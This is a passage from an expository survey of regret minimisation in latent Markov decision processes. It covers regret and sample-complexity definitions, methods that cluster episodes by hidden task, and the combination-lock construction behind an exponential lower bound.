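# Regret minimisation in latent Markov decision processes

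## What a latent MDP is and how regret is measured

A latent Markov decision process (latent MDP) is a model of decision-making over many short rounds. At the start of each round, one of several possible environments is picked at random, and the decision-maker never learns which. The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how programs can learn to act well from the rewards their actions bring. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a content website that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves and cannot see what type of visitor it has. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that crosses a city every day and has no sensor for the weather, which changes the pavement.

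Regret is the reward a learner gives up because it has to learn. If the learner keeps improving, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In an ordinary MDP, with no hidden environment, the best achievable growth is proportional to the square root of that number. This is not always possible in latent MDPs. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) proved in *RL for Latent MDPs* that, in some of them, any learner needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of environments. The theory is largely a search for conditions that rule such cases out, and comparing its results requires knowing how each one defines regret.

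### From one decision process to several

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has S states and A actions, both finite in number. Play runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the learner sees the current state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state and the time step, while a history-dependent policy may use everything seen so far in the episode. The value of a policy is the expected total reward it earns in an episode. In an ordinary MDP some memoryless policy is always optimal, because the past affects the future only through the current state.

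A latent MDP consists of M such processes, which share their states, their actions and the length H. Call each one a task. Task m has its own transition probabilities T_m(s′|s,a), its own reward probabilities R_m(r|s,a) and its own distribution ν_m over the first state. There are also mixing weights w_1, …, w_M, which add up to 1. At the start of every episode a fresh draw selects task m with probability w_m, and that task then governs all H steps. The value of a policy π is its average over the draw:

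V(π) = Σ_m w_m E_m[r_1 + … + r_H],

where E_m is the average when π plays in task m. The learner has to find a policy with high value although it starts out ignorant of the tasks. Papers differ in how much they give away at the outset. Kwon and colleagues take the weights to be equal for simplicity, whereas Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the learner knows the weights, the first-state distributions and the rewards, which leaves the transitions as the thing to learn.

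Papers also differ in how they scale rewards. Some cap the reward at 1 per step, so an episode's total can reach H, while others cap the total at 1. Dividing every reward by H converts the first convention to the second and also divides the regret by H. The general formulas below assume that the total reward per episode is at most 1.

Latent MDPs have also been called hidden-model, multi-model, concurrent and contextual MDPs. Some work under these names assumes the tasks are known and studies how to compute a policy. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, start from published models of cardiovascular risk that contradict each other, and look for one treatment rule for blood pressure and cholesterol that does well across them. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2018), in *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs*, treat the tasks as operating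 scenarios for a system. "Contextual" is the name most likely to mislead, because in the better-studied contextual decision processes the learner sees the context before it acts. With that information, a latent MDP would split into M separate ordinary problems.

### The hidden part and the belief

Latent MDPs are a special case of the partially observable MDP (POMDP), a model in which the learner receives only a signal about the true state. Chen and colleagues write a latent MDP as a POMDP whose true state is the pair (s, m). An action moves (s, m) to (s′, m) with probability T_m(s′|s,a), and the signal is s alone. Because m never changes within an episode, every observation in the episode bears on the same unknown, whereas in a general POMDP the hidden state can change before the learner has identified it.

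What a player who knows all the probabilities can infer about m is the belief, the probability of each task given the episode so far. After the first state s_1 it is

b(m) = w_m ν_m(s_1) / Σ_j w_j ν_j(s_1).

When the player then takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(m) = b(m) R_m(r|s,a) T_m(s′|s,a) / Σ_j b(j) R_j(r|s,a) T_j(s′|s,a).

The policy does not appear in the formula because the player chooses each action from the history alone, so the choice itself gives no evidence about the task. Evidence comes only from what follows the action. The current state, the time step and the belief together contain everything in the history that matters for choosing the next action.

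Let α_m(h) be the expected remaining reward after history h if the task is m and the player continues with its policy. Zhou and colleagues write the policy's value from h onward as Σ_m b_m(h) α_m(h), the average of α_m(h) under the belief. An optimal policy can then be found by working backwards from the last step, choosing at each history the action with the largest expected immediate reward plus future value. But the number of histories grows exponentially with H, and finding an optimal policy requires heavy computation even when the tasks are known.

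Some other models with hidden states don't require memory because the observation reveals the hidden state. In a block MDP, each observation can arise from only one hidden state. Once a learner has worked out which observations come from the same hidden state, it can identify that state from the current observation alone, so memoryless policies suffice. For a class of block MDPs whose hidden states are all easy to reach and to tell apart, van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, prove regret of order √T + n over T time steps, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of possible observations. Nothing similar is available for latent MDPs in general, where every task can show the learner the same state s, so the learner sees only S states while there are SM hidden state-task pairs.

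### An example with two actions

For example, a latent MDP might have one state, two equally likely tasks and two steps per episode. Action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in task 1 and 0.1 in task 2. Action b gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 in task 1 and 0.8 in task 2. Otherwise the reward is 0.

Averaged over the draw, each action gives an expected reward of 0.5. A memoryless policy cannot react to what happened at the first step, so its expected total reward over the episode is 1.00 regardless of which actions it chooses.

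A history-dependent player who knows the four probabilities can do better by opening with a. It gets a reward with probability 0.5, which raises its belief in task 1 from 0.5 to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Playing a again then gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, against 0.26 for b. If the first play gives no reward, the belief in task 1 drops to 0.1, and b gives an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, against 0.18 for a. The expected reward is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.78 for the second step and 0.50 + 0.78 = 1.28 for the episode. Opening with b and then choosing the better action for the updated belief gives 1.21.

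| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Always b | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| b first; then b after a reward, a after none | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| a first; then a after a reward, b after none | 1.73 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| Player told the task | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

The best overall policy gives up a little reward in task 1 and a lot in task 2 to avoid the very bad outcome of playing the wrong action twice.

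The discussion so far assumes known probabilities. A learner that starts without them needs more than the average reward of each action. Both averages are 0.5, as they would be if both actions were fair coins in every task, and in that case no policy could earn more than 1.00 on average. The learner can only tell the two cases apart from pairs of rewards. Two plays of a in one episode both yield a reward with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for fair coins. Kwon and colleagues make the general point for latent bandits, which are latent MDPs with a single state, like this one. Once H exceeds 1, earlier rewards are correlated with later ones, and a learner has to track the correlations. An ordinary bandit method is optimal when H = 1, because there is no second step on which to use them.

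Action a is the better opening because it tells the tasks apart more sharply. The usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q lie is their total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max_E |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between the two tasks is 0.8 for the reward of a and 0.6 for the reward of b. When the two tasks are equally likely, the best guess after one observation is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so a player can identify the task 90% of the time after a and 80% of the time after b. Some papers use the ℓ1 distance, which is the same sum without the factor ½. A gap of δ between tasks in ℓ1 distance is a gap of δ/2 in total variation, which matters when comparing theorems from different papers.

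Total variation distance also bounds how much a wrong model can distort a policy's value. Suppose a policy is run in both the true latent MDP and a learner's estimate of it, and the two resulting distributions over whole episodes, including rewards, are within distance d of each other. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, the policy's values in the two models differ by at most d. A learner can therefore be wrong about the individual tasks and still choose a good policy, provided it predicts whole episodes accurately. This matters when episodes are short, because the data may not determine the tasks at all.

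### What regret compares

Write V★ for the value of the best history-dependent policy, 1.28 in the example. If the learner plays policy π_k in episode k, its regret over K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ_k (V★ − V(π_k)).

The benchmark is a player who knows every probability in the model but, in the words of Zhou and colleagues, "also does not know the context". This player's best policy averages 1.28 per episode and has zero regret. A player who always picks a has an avoidable loss of 0.28 per episode, or 2,800 over 10,000 episodes. The 1.70 averaged by a player who is told the task would be the wrong benchmark, because even the best possible policy would fall short of it by 0.42 per episode, or 4,200 in all. No learning could reduce that loss, since it arises because the player isn't told which task was drawn.

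If regret grows like √K, the learner's average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, whereas if regret is proportional to K, the average loss stays constant. No algorithm can achieve a better rate than √K in general, because an ordinary MDP is a latent MDP with M = 1, and the worst-case regret for ordinary MDPs is at least of order √(SAK).

Because finding a policy that achieves V★ takes so much computation, many results assume a planning oracle, which takes a full description of a latent MDP and returns a policy whose value is at least ρ_1V★ − ρ_2, with ρ_1 between 0 and 1 and ρ_2 at least 0. The regret relative to the oracle is Σ_k (ρ_1V★ − ρ_2 − V(π_k)). Kwon and colleagues give two examples in their 2021 paper. Point-based value iteration, which plans over a grid of beliefs with spacing ε_d, achieves ρ_1 = 1 and ρ_2 = ε_dH² when the reward at each step is at most 1. The best memoryless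 policy achieves ρ_1 = 1/M and ρ_2 = 0.

The factor 1/M has a short proof. Let V_m be the most a player could earn in task m if told the task. Then V★ is at most Σ_m w_mV_m, so at least one of the M terms is V★/M or more. The memoryless policy that is best for that task earns that term plus whatever it earns in the other tasks, for a total of at least V★/M.

A player can have low regret relative to a weak oracle and still perform poorly. In the example, setting ρ_1 = ½ lowers the benchmark to 0.64. A player who always picks a then has a regret of −0.36 per episode, but still earns 0.28 less per episode than the best policy. Regret relative to the oracle is close to plain regret only when ρ_1 is 1 and ρ_2 is small.

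### Sample complexity, and what it implies about regret

Many theorems about latent MDPs bound sample complexity instead of regret. Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs before it can output, with high probability, a policy whose value is within a user-chosen tolerance ε of V★. Reward lost during learning does not count, so the learner may perform terribly in every episode as long as the data are useful. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues for these "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees where someone has to certify a policy before using it, as with a treatment policy learned from hospital records. Regret is the more natural measure for a website that earns revenue while it learns.

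Low regret implies low sample complexity. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives the argument for ordinary MDPs, and it carries over unchanged to latent MDPs. If the learner runs for K episodes and we pick one of its K policies uniformly at random, the expected loss of that policy is Regret(K)/K. If regret is at most c√K, the expected loss is at most c/√K, which is at most ε once K reaches c²/ε². By Markov's inequality, the policy's loss is at most three times its expectation with probability at least 2/3, so a constant factor more episodes ensures that the loss is at most ε with that probability.

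Going the other way costs something. Suppose a method finds a policy within ε of the best after C/ε² episodes, where C collects the dependence on M, S, A and H. The obvious way to keep regret low is to explore first and then commit: run the method, then play its policy for the rest of the K episodes. Each exploratory episode loses at most 1, because the total reward is at most 1, and each later one loses at most ε. Leaving aside the small chance that the method fails,

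Regret(K) ≤ C/ε² + εK.

A small ε makes the first term large and a large ε the second. Setting the derivative −2C/ε³ + K to zero gives ε = (2C/K)^(1/3), and putting this back gives

Regret(K) ≤ 1.89 C^(1/3) K^(2/3).

The regret bound grows with K to the power 2/3. With C = 1,000 and K = 1 billion episodes, the learner explores for about 6.3 million episodes, ε is about 0.013, and the regret bound is about 19 million, whereas a bound of √(CK) would be 1 million. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) contains the same calculation, with the same exponents, for problems with discounted future rewards and no episodes.

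A PAC guarantee of order 1/ε² does not by itself imply square-root regret, however it is converted. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) give an MDP and an algorithm that meets such a guarantee but still has regret of order at least K^(2/3). The guarantee applies to one value of ε and does not limit how bad the exploratory episodes are. Many algorithms built for such guarantees also stop learning once they have a policy within ε of optimal, so they can keep losing up to ε per episode indefinitely. A proof of square-root regret for a latent MDP therefore has to control the losses during learning as well as the quality of the final policy.

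Dann and colleagues propose a stronger condition, Uniform-PAC, that does control them. In its simplest form, it requires that with high probability, for every ε at once, the learner plays a policy more than ε short of the best in at most C/ε² episodes. If the j-th largest loss among the K episodes is x, then for any ε below x at least j episodes lose more than ε, so j is at most C/ε². Since this holds for every such ε, x is at most √(C/j). Adding these bounds for j from 1 to K gives a total regret of at most 2√(CK).

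## 2013 to 2023: Sorting long episodes by task

In the two-action example, the player had only one step to learn about its task. If an episode lasts thousands of steps, a learner can estimate the task's transition and reward probabilities from that episode alone. It can then group episodes with similar estimates, pool the data within each group and treat each group as an ordinary MDP. The earliest guarantees for learning in latent MDPs rely on this method.

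### Learning the tasks first and recognising them later

Brunskill and Li (2013) wrote *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* with applications such as tutoring software in mind, where students may fall into a few types that learn differently. Their learner plays K episodes of H steps, and each episode takes place in one of M unknown tasks. In the first phase, the learner treats every episode as a new problem and runs E³, an algorithm for ordinary MDPs that explores poorly known state-action pairs before trying to earn reward. The learner then sorts the episodes into groups.

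The sorting assumes a gap Γ between tasks, meaning that any two tasks differ by more than Γ at some state-action pair, measured by the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance between their lists of next-state probabilities and mean rewards. If the estimates from each episode are within Γ/4 of the truth at every state-action pair, then estimates from two episodes of the same task are at most Γ/2 apart everywhere. Estimates from two episodes of different tasks are more than Γ/2 apart somewhere, so a threshold of Γ/2 sorts the episodes without error.

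Reaching accuracy Γ/4 takes on the order of 1/Γ² visits to each of the SA state-action pairs, up to logarithmic factors. To ensure the learner can reach every pair, Brunskill and Li assume that it can travel from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, where D is the diameter of the MDP. By Markov's inequality, such a trip takes at most 2D steps with probability at least ½, so each visit takes on the order of D steps and the episode needs a length of order DSA/Γ². The learner also has to spread its visits out. With its usual settings, E³ might spend the episode refining its estimates of some pairs and visit the ones that distinguish the tasks too rarely, so Brunskill and Li first run it to accuracy Γ everywhere and only then to the finer accuracy that good play requires.

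The learner must know Γ, D and an upper bound on M in advance, and no task may be too rare. If the rarest task has weight w_min, the learner encounters every task with probability at least 1 − η during a first phase of (1/w_min) ln(M/η) episodes.

In the second phase, the learner starts each episode with up to M candidate models. After each transition, it compares the candidates in pairs by the squared error of their predictions. Where the true model differs from another candidate, its error is smaller on average, and this advantage accumulates until the learner can discard the other candidate. The learner treats a state-action pair as known once the remaining candidates agree about it, even if it hasn't visited that pair in this episode. When only one candidate is left, the learner adds the new data to that model's group and can use all the data in it.

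Brunskill and Li count the steps at which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy for the current task. Let N be the largest number of states that can follow any one state-action pair. Up to logarithms and factors common to both cases, learning an episode's task from scratch takes cNSA such steps, where c grows like 1/ε², and an episode in the second phase takes cNM + DM²/Γ². The number of tasks, M, replaces the number of state-action pairs, SA, which is a large reduction if there are three types of student and thousands of pairs. The size of the environment can still matter, since N can be as large as S and D is usually larger in larger environments. Even if the old data are useless for an episode, the learner does no worse than E³ alone, up to logarithmic factors.

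They tested the method on a 5×5 grid with four actions and three equally likely tasks, which differed only in where the rewards were. Each round had 150 episodes of 3,000 steps, or 30 steps for every state-action pair, and the first phase took 13 of the episodes. Over 20 rounds, the method collected significantly more total reward than a Bayesian method that Wilson and colleagues published in 2007. The Bayesian method did better at first but hardly improved, and the tasks it learned were blends of the true ones, probably because it never explored deliberately. The episodes were easy to sort, however, because each task had a corner that gave a reward with probability 0.99, and the same corner gave none in another task.

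### Cluster, explore, classify, exploit

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption that tasks are drawn from a fixed distribution and let the environment choose them in any way, even adversarially. Their method, CECE (cluster, explore, classify, exploit), divides the episodes into batches. Before each batch, it clusters all past episodes into M groups. In each new episode, it explores for T_E steps, picks the group whose model best fits the data from those steps, and plays that model's best policy for the rest of the episode.

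Each part can be replaced, and Hallak and colleagues analyse a deliberately simple version. It explores by choosing actions uniformly at random, and it clusters by trying every division of the episodes into M groups. This clustering is far too slow for practical use, but it allows a simple proof. The proof assumes that each task accounts for at least some fixed share of the episodes, that each state-action pair takes up at least a share α of the steps in every episode, and that the tasks' transition probabilities differ by at least δ in ℓ1 distance. The last assumption is stated for every state-action pair, but the proof measures the distance between two tasks by their largest gap over all pairs.

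Their bound on the loss has four parts: the T_E steps spent exploring, the risk of picking the wrong group, the errors in the groups' models, and the risk that the clustering fails. Only the last shrinks as episodes accumulate. More episodes don't eliminate the model errors because, at any fixed episode length, some share of episodes will be unrepresentative of their task and can end up in the wrong group, distorting its estimates.

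Hallak and colleagues measure regret against a player who is told the task, and they point out that this regret therefore always grows linearly with the number of episodes. Brunskill and Li count bad steps against the same benchmark, and every new episode adds to the count. The choice of benchmark matters less in long episodes, because a player who needs T_E of H steps to recognise the task loses about a fraction T_E/H of the reward, provided the player can recover from wherever exploration leads. But neither paper shows that the average loss per episode goes to zero.

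### How long the episodes have to be

The required episode length H depends on how many samples it takes to estimate a probability distribution over S outcomes. After n visits to a state-action pair, the ℓ1 distance between the observed next-state frequencies and the true probabilities exceeds x with probability at most e^(S − nx²/2). This bound is below 1 only when n exceeds 2S/x², so detecting a gap of δ takes on the order of S/δ² visits. Hallak and colleagues therefore require H to be of order S/(αδ²), up to a logarithmic factor. There are SA pairs, so α can't exceed 1/(SA), and H must be at least of order S²A/δ².

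With S = 15, A = 3 and δ = 0.2, this is 225 × 3/0.04, or about 17,000 steps, before constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of states or halving the gap quadruples it. Kwon and colleagues used the same S and A in their 2021 experiments, but their episodes had 30 steps, too few to visit all 45 state-action pairs even once.

Kwon and colleagues also attribute the requirement S²A/δ² to Brunskill and Li, whose own formula is DSA/Γ². Here δ is an ℓ1 distance and Γ is an ℓ2 distance. If a difference of δ in ℓ1 distance is spread evenly over S next states, it is δ/√S in ℓ2 distance. Substituting Γ = δ/√S into Brunskill and Li's formula gives DS²A/δ², which is the first expression multiplied by the diameter D.

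Hallak and colleagues generated 100 episodes from five random tasks with 100 states and two actions, then clustered the episodes by their observed transition frequencies using K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. The clustering failed completely when episodes were shorter than about 4,000 steps, or 20 per state-action pair, but almost always succeeded at 8,000 steps. Adding more episodes improved the clustering when the episodes were long enough, but didn't prevent it from failing when they were too short.

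The main weakness of sorting episodes by their individual estimates is that each episode has to contain enough data to describe its own task, because data from other episodes can't help until the sorting is done. Chen and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that these early methods need H to be much larger than SA, as well as further restrictions such as a bounded diameter.

### Learning from recorded trajectories

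Often someone else has already collected the data, such as a website's logs of past visits or a hospital's records of past treatments. The learner then has a fixed set of trajectories (records of the states and actions in each episode), without labels for which task produced each one. It doesn't explore, and it has no regret because it collects no reward while it learns. The main questions are whether it can recover the tasks, and how many trajectories it needs and of what length.

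The simplest version has no actions. Each trajectory comes from one of M Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Blumen and colleagues introduced this mixture of Markov chains in 1955 to describe how different kinds of workers move between jobs. Later researchers applied it to web browsing, app use and music playlists. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees* (Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2023) gives navigation apps as another source of such data.

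A learner can recover the chains without being able to sort the trajectories. *On Mixtures of Markov Chains* (Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2016) shows that, under mild conditions, the frequencies of trajectories only three states long determine all the chains, even though no one could tell which chain produced a particular trajectory. In a single Markov chain, once we know the middle state, the first state gives no further information about the third. In a mixture it does, because the first state is evidence about which chain is running. The correlation between the first and third states therefore carries information about the hidden chains, just as the correlation between two rewards did in the two-action example.

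*TRAIL-IRL* (2026) contains a related result for trajectories whose sources differ in their rewards and in their temperature, a measure of how randomly they choose actions. If two such mixtures give the same probability to every sequence up to a certain finite length, they agree on sequences of every length, so observing longer ones adds no information in principle. Longer trajectories also can't replace additional ones. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) points out that a single trajectory from a mixture of two chains can't reveal both, since it comes from only one of them.

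Using triples requires a lot of data. With actions included, a learner has to estimate about S³A³ frequencies, or 91,000 for S = 15 and A = 3. Gupta and colleagues do not say how many trajectories are needed to make these estimates accurate enough.

### Clustering with data from all trajectories

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, first use all the trajectories together to find which differences between them are useful for sorting, and then sort them. Their method handles actions. It requires M, but not the tasks, their weights or the policies that generated the trajectories.

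They make two assumptions. First, under the recorded policy, the frequencies of state-action pairs converge to long-run values. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the distribution of the current pair is within total variation distance ¼ of the long-run one, wherever the trajectory started. Second, every two tasks have a state-action pair that makes up at least a fraction α of the long-run steps in both, and at which their next-state probabilities differ by at least Δ in ℓ2 distance. The tasks may be identical everywhere else.

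**Subspace estimation.** At a given state-action pair, each task has a vector of S next-state probabilities. There are only M such vectors, so they lie in a subspace of at most M dimensions. In an environment with 64 states and two tasks, two numbers are enough to describe where a task's vector lies in that subspace, and variation in the other 62 dimensions is noise. The method estimates the subspace as follows:

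1. Cut each trajectory into four equal segments and keep the second and fourth.
2. From each of these two segments, estimate the vector of next-state probabilities. Call the estimates p̂₁ and p̂₂.
3. Average the matrix p̂₁p̂₂ᵀ over all trajectories that visit the pair in both segments.
4. Take the M leading eigenvectors of the average (after adding its transpose to make it symmetric).

If task m has the true vector P_m and accounts for a share v_m of these trajectories, the average is close to Σ_m v_mP_mP_mᵀ, whose eigenvectors span the subspace. Two segments are needed because using a single estimate p̂ = P + e twice would add the average of eeᵀ, which doesn't vanish however many trajectories there are. A quarter of the trajectory lies between the two segments, so the errors in p̂₁ and p̂₂ are almost independent and their product averages out to nearly zero.

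**Clustering.** To compare two trajectories, the method takes the difference between their estimates at each frequently visited pair, separately for each of the two segments. It projects both differences onto the subspace and takes their inner product. The largest inner product over all frequently visited pairs is the estimated squared distance between the trajectories. It should be near 0 if they share a task and at least about Δ² if they don't. With enough data, no estimate falls between Δ²/4 and Δ²/2, so any threshold in that range sorts the trajectories correctly.

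When trajectories are too short to cluster perfectly, Kausik and colleagues refine the clusters by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the tasks from the current groups and reassigning trajectories to match those estimates. They estimate the final model of each task from the pooled transition counts of its group, and assign any trajectory left out of the clustering to the task whose model fits it best.

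With high probability, the method labels every trajectory correctly if, up to logarithmic factors, the length H is of order M^(3/2) t_mix/(α³Δ⁶) and the number of trajectories is of order M²S/(w_min²α³Δ⁸). S appears in the number of trajectories but not in their length, because the method estimates the subspace from all the trajectories together.

The experiments used 1,000 trajectories from an 8×8 grid with two tasks. In the second task, moves were more likely to end in the worst neighbouring cell. The mixing time was about 25 steps, and the clustering error fell sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long, a little under three mixing times. That is too short to visit every state-action pair even once, so clustering each trajectory's full set of estimates, as Hallak and colleagues do, would have had little data to use. The choice of subspace also mattered, because projecting onto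 a random one gave poor results until it had about 50 of the 64 dimensions. The full method labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly on average, against 73.2% for EM started from random guesses, which often got stuck at a poor solution.

### What the recorded policy visited

The guarantee depends on the size of the environment more than is obvious from the formula, because α is a share of the steps. If the recorded policy visits all state-action pairs equally often, α is 1/(SA), and for S = 15 and A = 3 the factor 1/α³ in the length is again about 91,000. Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, object that for chains without actions that visit their states about equally often, the required length grows like S³ and the number of trajectories like S⁴. Kausik and colleagues call their dependence on α and Δ conservative, and their method's success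 at 60 to 70 steps supports this. Still, the length does not depend on S only if every two tasks differ somewhere the recorded policy visits often.

Lee and colleagues replace the single best place to tell two chains apart with a total over all states. Their measure is built on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P, Q) = Σ_x P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is the average evidence for P over Q, on a logarithmic scale, from one observation drawn from P. Let π_k(s) be the long-run share of time that chain k spends in state s, and p_k(·|s) its next-state probabilities. Then the average evidence per step that the chain is k and not j is

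𝒟_kj = Σ_s π_k(s) KL(p_k(·|s), p_j(·|s)).

𝒟 is the smallest of these values over all pairs of chains. Over H steps, the evidence against the most similar alternative adds up to about H𝒟. Lee and colleagues prove that, with a large number of trajectories, any method that also works for slightly different group sizes must mislabel a share of the trajectories of at least order e^(−2H𝒟). Labelling all N trajectories correctly requires H𝒟 to grow at least in proportion to log N. More trajectories therefore can't make up for short ones when the goal is to label each one, which fits the failures Hallak and colleagues saw below 4,000 steps.

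Lee and colleagues' method comes close to this limit. It first clusters the trajectories by their transition frequencies, giving less weight to states that a trajectory rarely visited, because the estimates there are noisier. It then pools the data in each cluster and reassigns each trajectory once, to the chain that makes it most likely. The share of misclassified trajectories falls like e^(−CγH𝒟), where C is a constant that depends on how much the chains' probabilities differ and γ is roughly the inverse of the mixing time. For chains that visit their states equally often, the required length grows like S² when S is at least M. This improves on S³ but is no better than the S²A/δ² of Hallak and colleagues, which also grows like S² when there is a single action. Lee and colleagues suspect that their lower bound is too low, since it applies even to methods that are given the chains' probabilities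 in advance.

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the first stage alone made fewer errors than the method of Kausik and colleagues on three artificial chains with ten states. These chains came from a family that Lee and colleagues had constructed to make the two measures of separation differ greatly. The full method also did much better than that of Kausik and colleagues on listening histories from the music service Last.fm.

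Recorded trajectories can differ in the policy that chose the actions as well as in the task. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the case of a single MDP, where the aim is to group trajectories by the policy that produced them. In a latent MDP, these groups could be mistaken for tasks. Kausik and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantee by comparing only what happens after a given action in a given state. In their experiment, they used the same policy in both tasks so that differences in behaviour couldn't help tell the tasks apart.

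No method can make up for data that the recorded policy didn't collect. Suppose two types of patient respond alike to one treatment but differently to another, and the doctors in the records prescribed only the first. No number of these records can separate the types. Even when the sorting is perfect, Kausik and colleagues can guarantee accurate transition probabilities only at state-action pairs that the policy visited often. The group sizes estimate the weights of the tasks, so together with the models and the recorded rewards they describe a latent MDP that a planning oracle could take as input. But the best policy for the true latent MDP may depend on actions that the records barely cover, and a learner with fixed data can't try them.

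## 2021: Why learning can take exponentially many episodes

A learner that chooses its own actions can try what the records leave out. In some latent MDPs, however, it has to try almost every sequence of actions before it finds a good one. Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that there are latent MDPs in which finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of

(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. The abstract of their paper states the bound more loosely, as (SA)^M. In both versions the number of tasks is in the exponent. The bound is about data, so unlimited computing power doesn't help, and it applies even when every transition in every task is deterministic.

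### An ordinary combination lock

The proof builds a hidden combination lock into the tasks. In an ordinary MDP, a combination lock is a row of states with one right action in each. The right action leads to the next state, a wrong one ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end of the row. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this example to show that naive exploration can fail badly. With two actions and H steps, a learner that acts at random needs about 2^H episodes to reach the reward.

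A systematic learner needs far fewer episodes. As *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, standard methods that favour untried actions open the lock in a number of episodes polynomial in H. The learner sees whether each action has moved it forward, so it can find the right action for the first step, then for the second, and so on. With three steps and ten actions, 30 episodes are enough, although there are 1,000 combinations.

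Kwon and colleagues construct a latent MDP in which the learner still sees whether it has advanced, but can't infer anything from this about the action it just took.

### A three-digit code hidden in three tasks

Suppose there are three equally likely tasks, each with three steps and ten actions, numbered 0 to 9. The correct action sequence is 4, 7, 2. Each step has its own state, and a fourth state is a sink that gives no reward and that the learner can never leave. At each of the first two steps, the learner either moves on or falls into the sink. The tasks differ in which actions make it fall.

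| Step | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 moves on; the rest fall | Every action moves on | 4 falls; the rest move on |
| 2 | 7 moves on; the rest fall | 7 falls; the rest move on | 7 moves on; the rest fall |
| 3 | 2 pays 1; the rest pay 0 | Every action pays 0 | Every action pays 0 |

Only task 1 ever pays. The best policy plays 4, 7, 2 and earns ⅓ on average, while every other sequence earns nothing.

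Task 1 alone would be an ordinary lock. The other two tasks cancel its feedback. If the learner opens with 4, it falls in task 3 and moves on in tasks 1 and 2. If it opens with anything else, it falls in task 1 and moves on in tasks 2 and 3. The probability of falling is ⅓ in both cases. The same thing happens at the second step:

| First two actions | Falls at step 1 | Falls at step 2 | Reaches step 3 |
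|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 7 | Task 3 | Task 2 | Task 1 |
| 4, then not 7 | Task 3 | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| Not 4, then 7 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| Not 4, then not 7 | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 2 |

The learner sees how far it got (the column) but not which task it was in. Each column has probability ⅓ in every row, so the first two actions don't affect the distribution of what the learner sees before the last step. They only determine which task the learner will be in if it reaches that step. It gets a reward only if that task is task 1 and it then plays action 2.

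Falling into the sink therefore gives no evidence about the code. The learner can rule out a sequence only by reaching step 3 and getting no reward, and it reaches step 3 in one episode out of three. Testing half of the 1,000 sequences takes about 1,500 episodes on average. If someone told the learner after each episode which task it had faced, it could keep only the episodes from task 1 and find the digits one at a time, in no more than about 90 episodes on average.

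### The same construction for any number of tasks

With M tasks the code has M digits, a_1, …, a_M, and there are M + 1 states. At each step t before the last, the tasks fall into three groups:

- In task M − t + 1, the right action a_t leads to the sink and every other action moves on.
- In task 1 and in tasks M − t + 2 to M, a_t moves on and every other action leads to the sink.
- In the remaining tasks, every action moves on.

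At the last step, a_M pays 1 in task 1, and nothing else pays.

Exactly one more task drops out at each step, whatever the learner does. Suppose that just before step t, exactly one task from the second group is still possible, along with all the tasks in the other two groups. This is true at step 1, where the second group contains only task 1. If the learner plays a_t, task M − t + 1 drops out and the task from the second group stays. If it plays any other action, the task from the second group drops out and task M − t + 1 takes its place. Either way, one task remains from the group that will need the right action at step t + 1, so the argument repeats.

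Before step t, M − t + 1 equally likely tasks remain. One of them drops out at step t, so the probability of falling is 1/(M − t + 1) for every action. The learner reaches the last step with probability 1/M, and it is then in task 1 only if all its earlier actions were right.

Memory doesn't help here, because until the last step the learner can learn from its history only that it hasn't fallen yet. Every deterministic policy therefore amounts to a fixed sequence of M actions. There are A^M such sequences, and all but one produce exactly the same distribution of observations.

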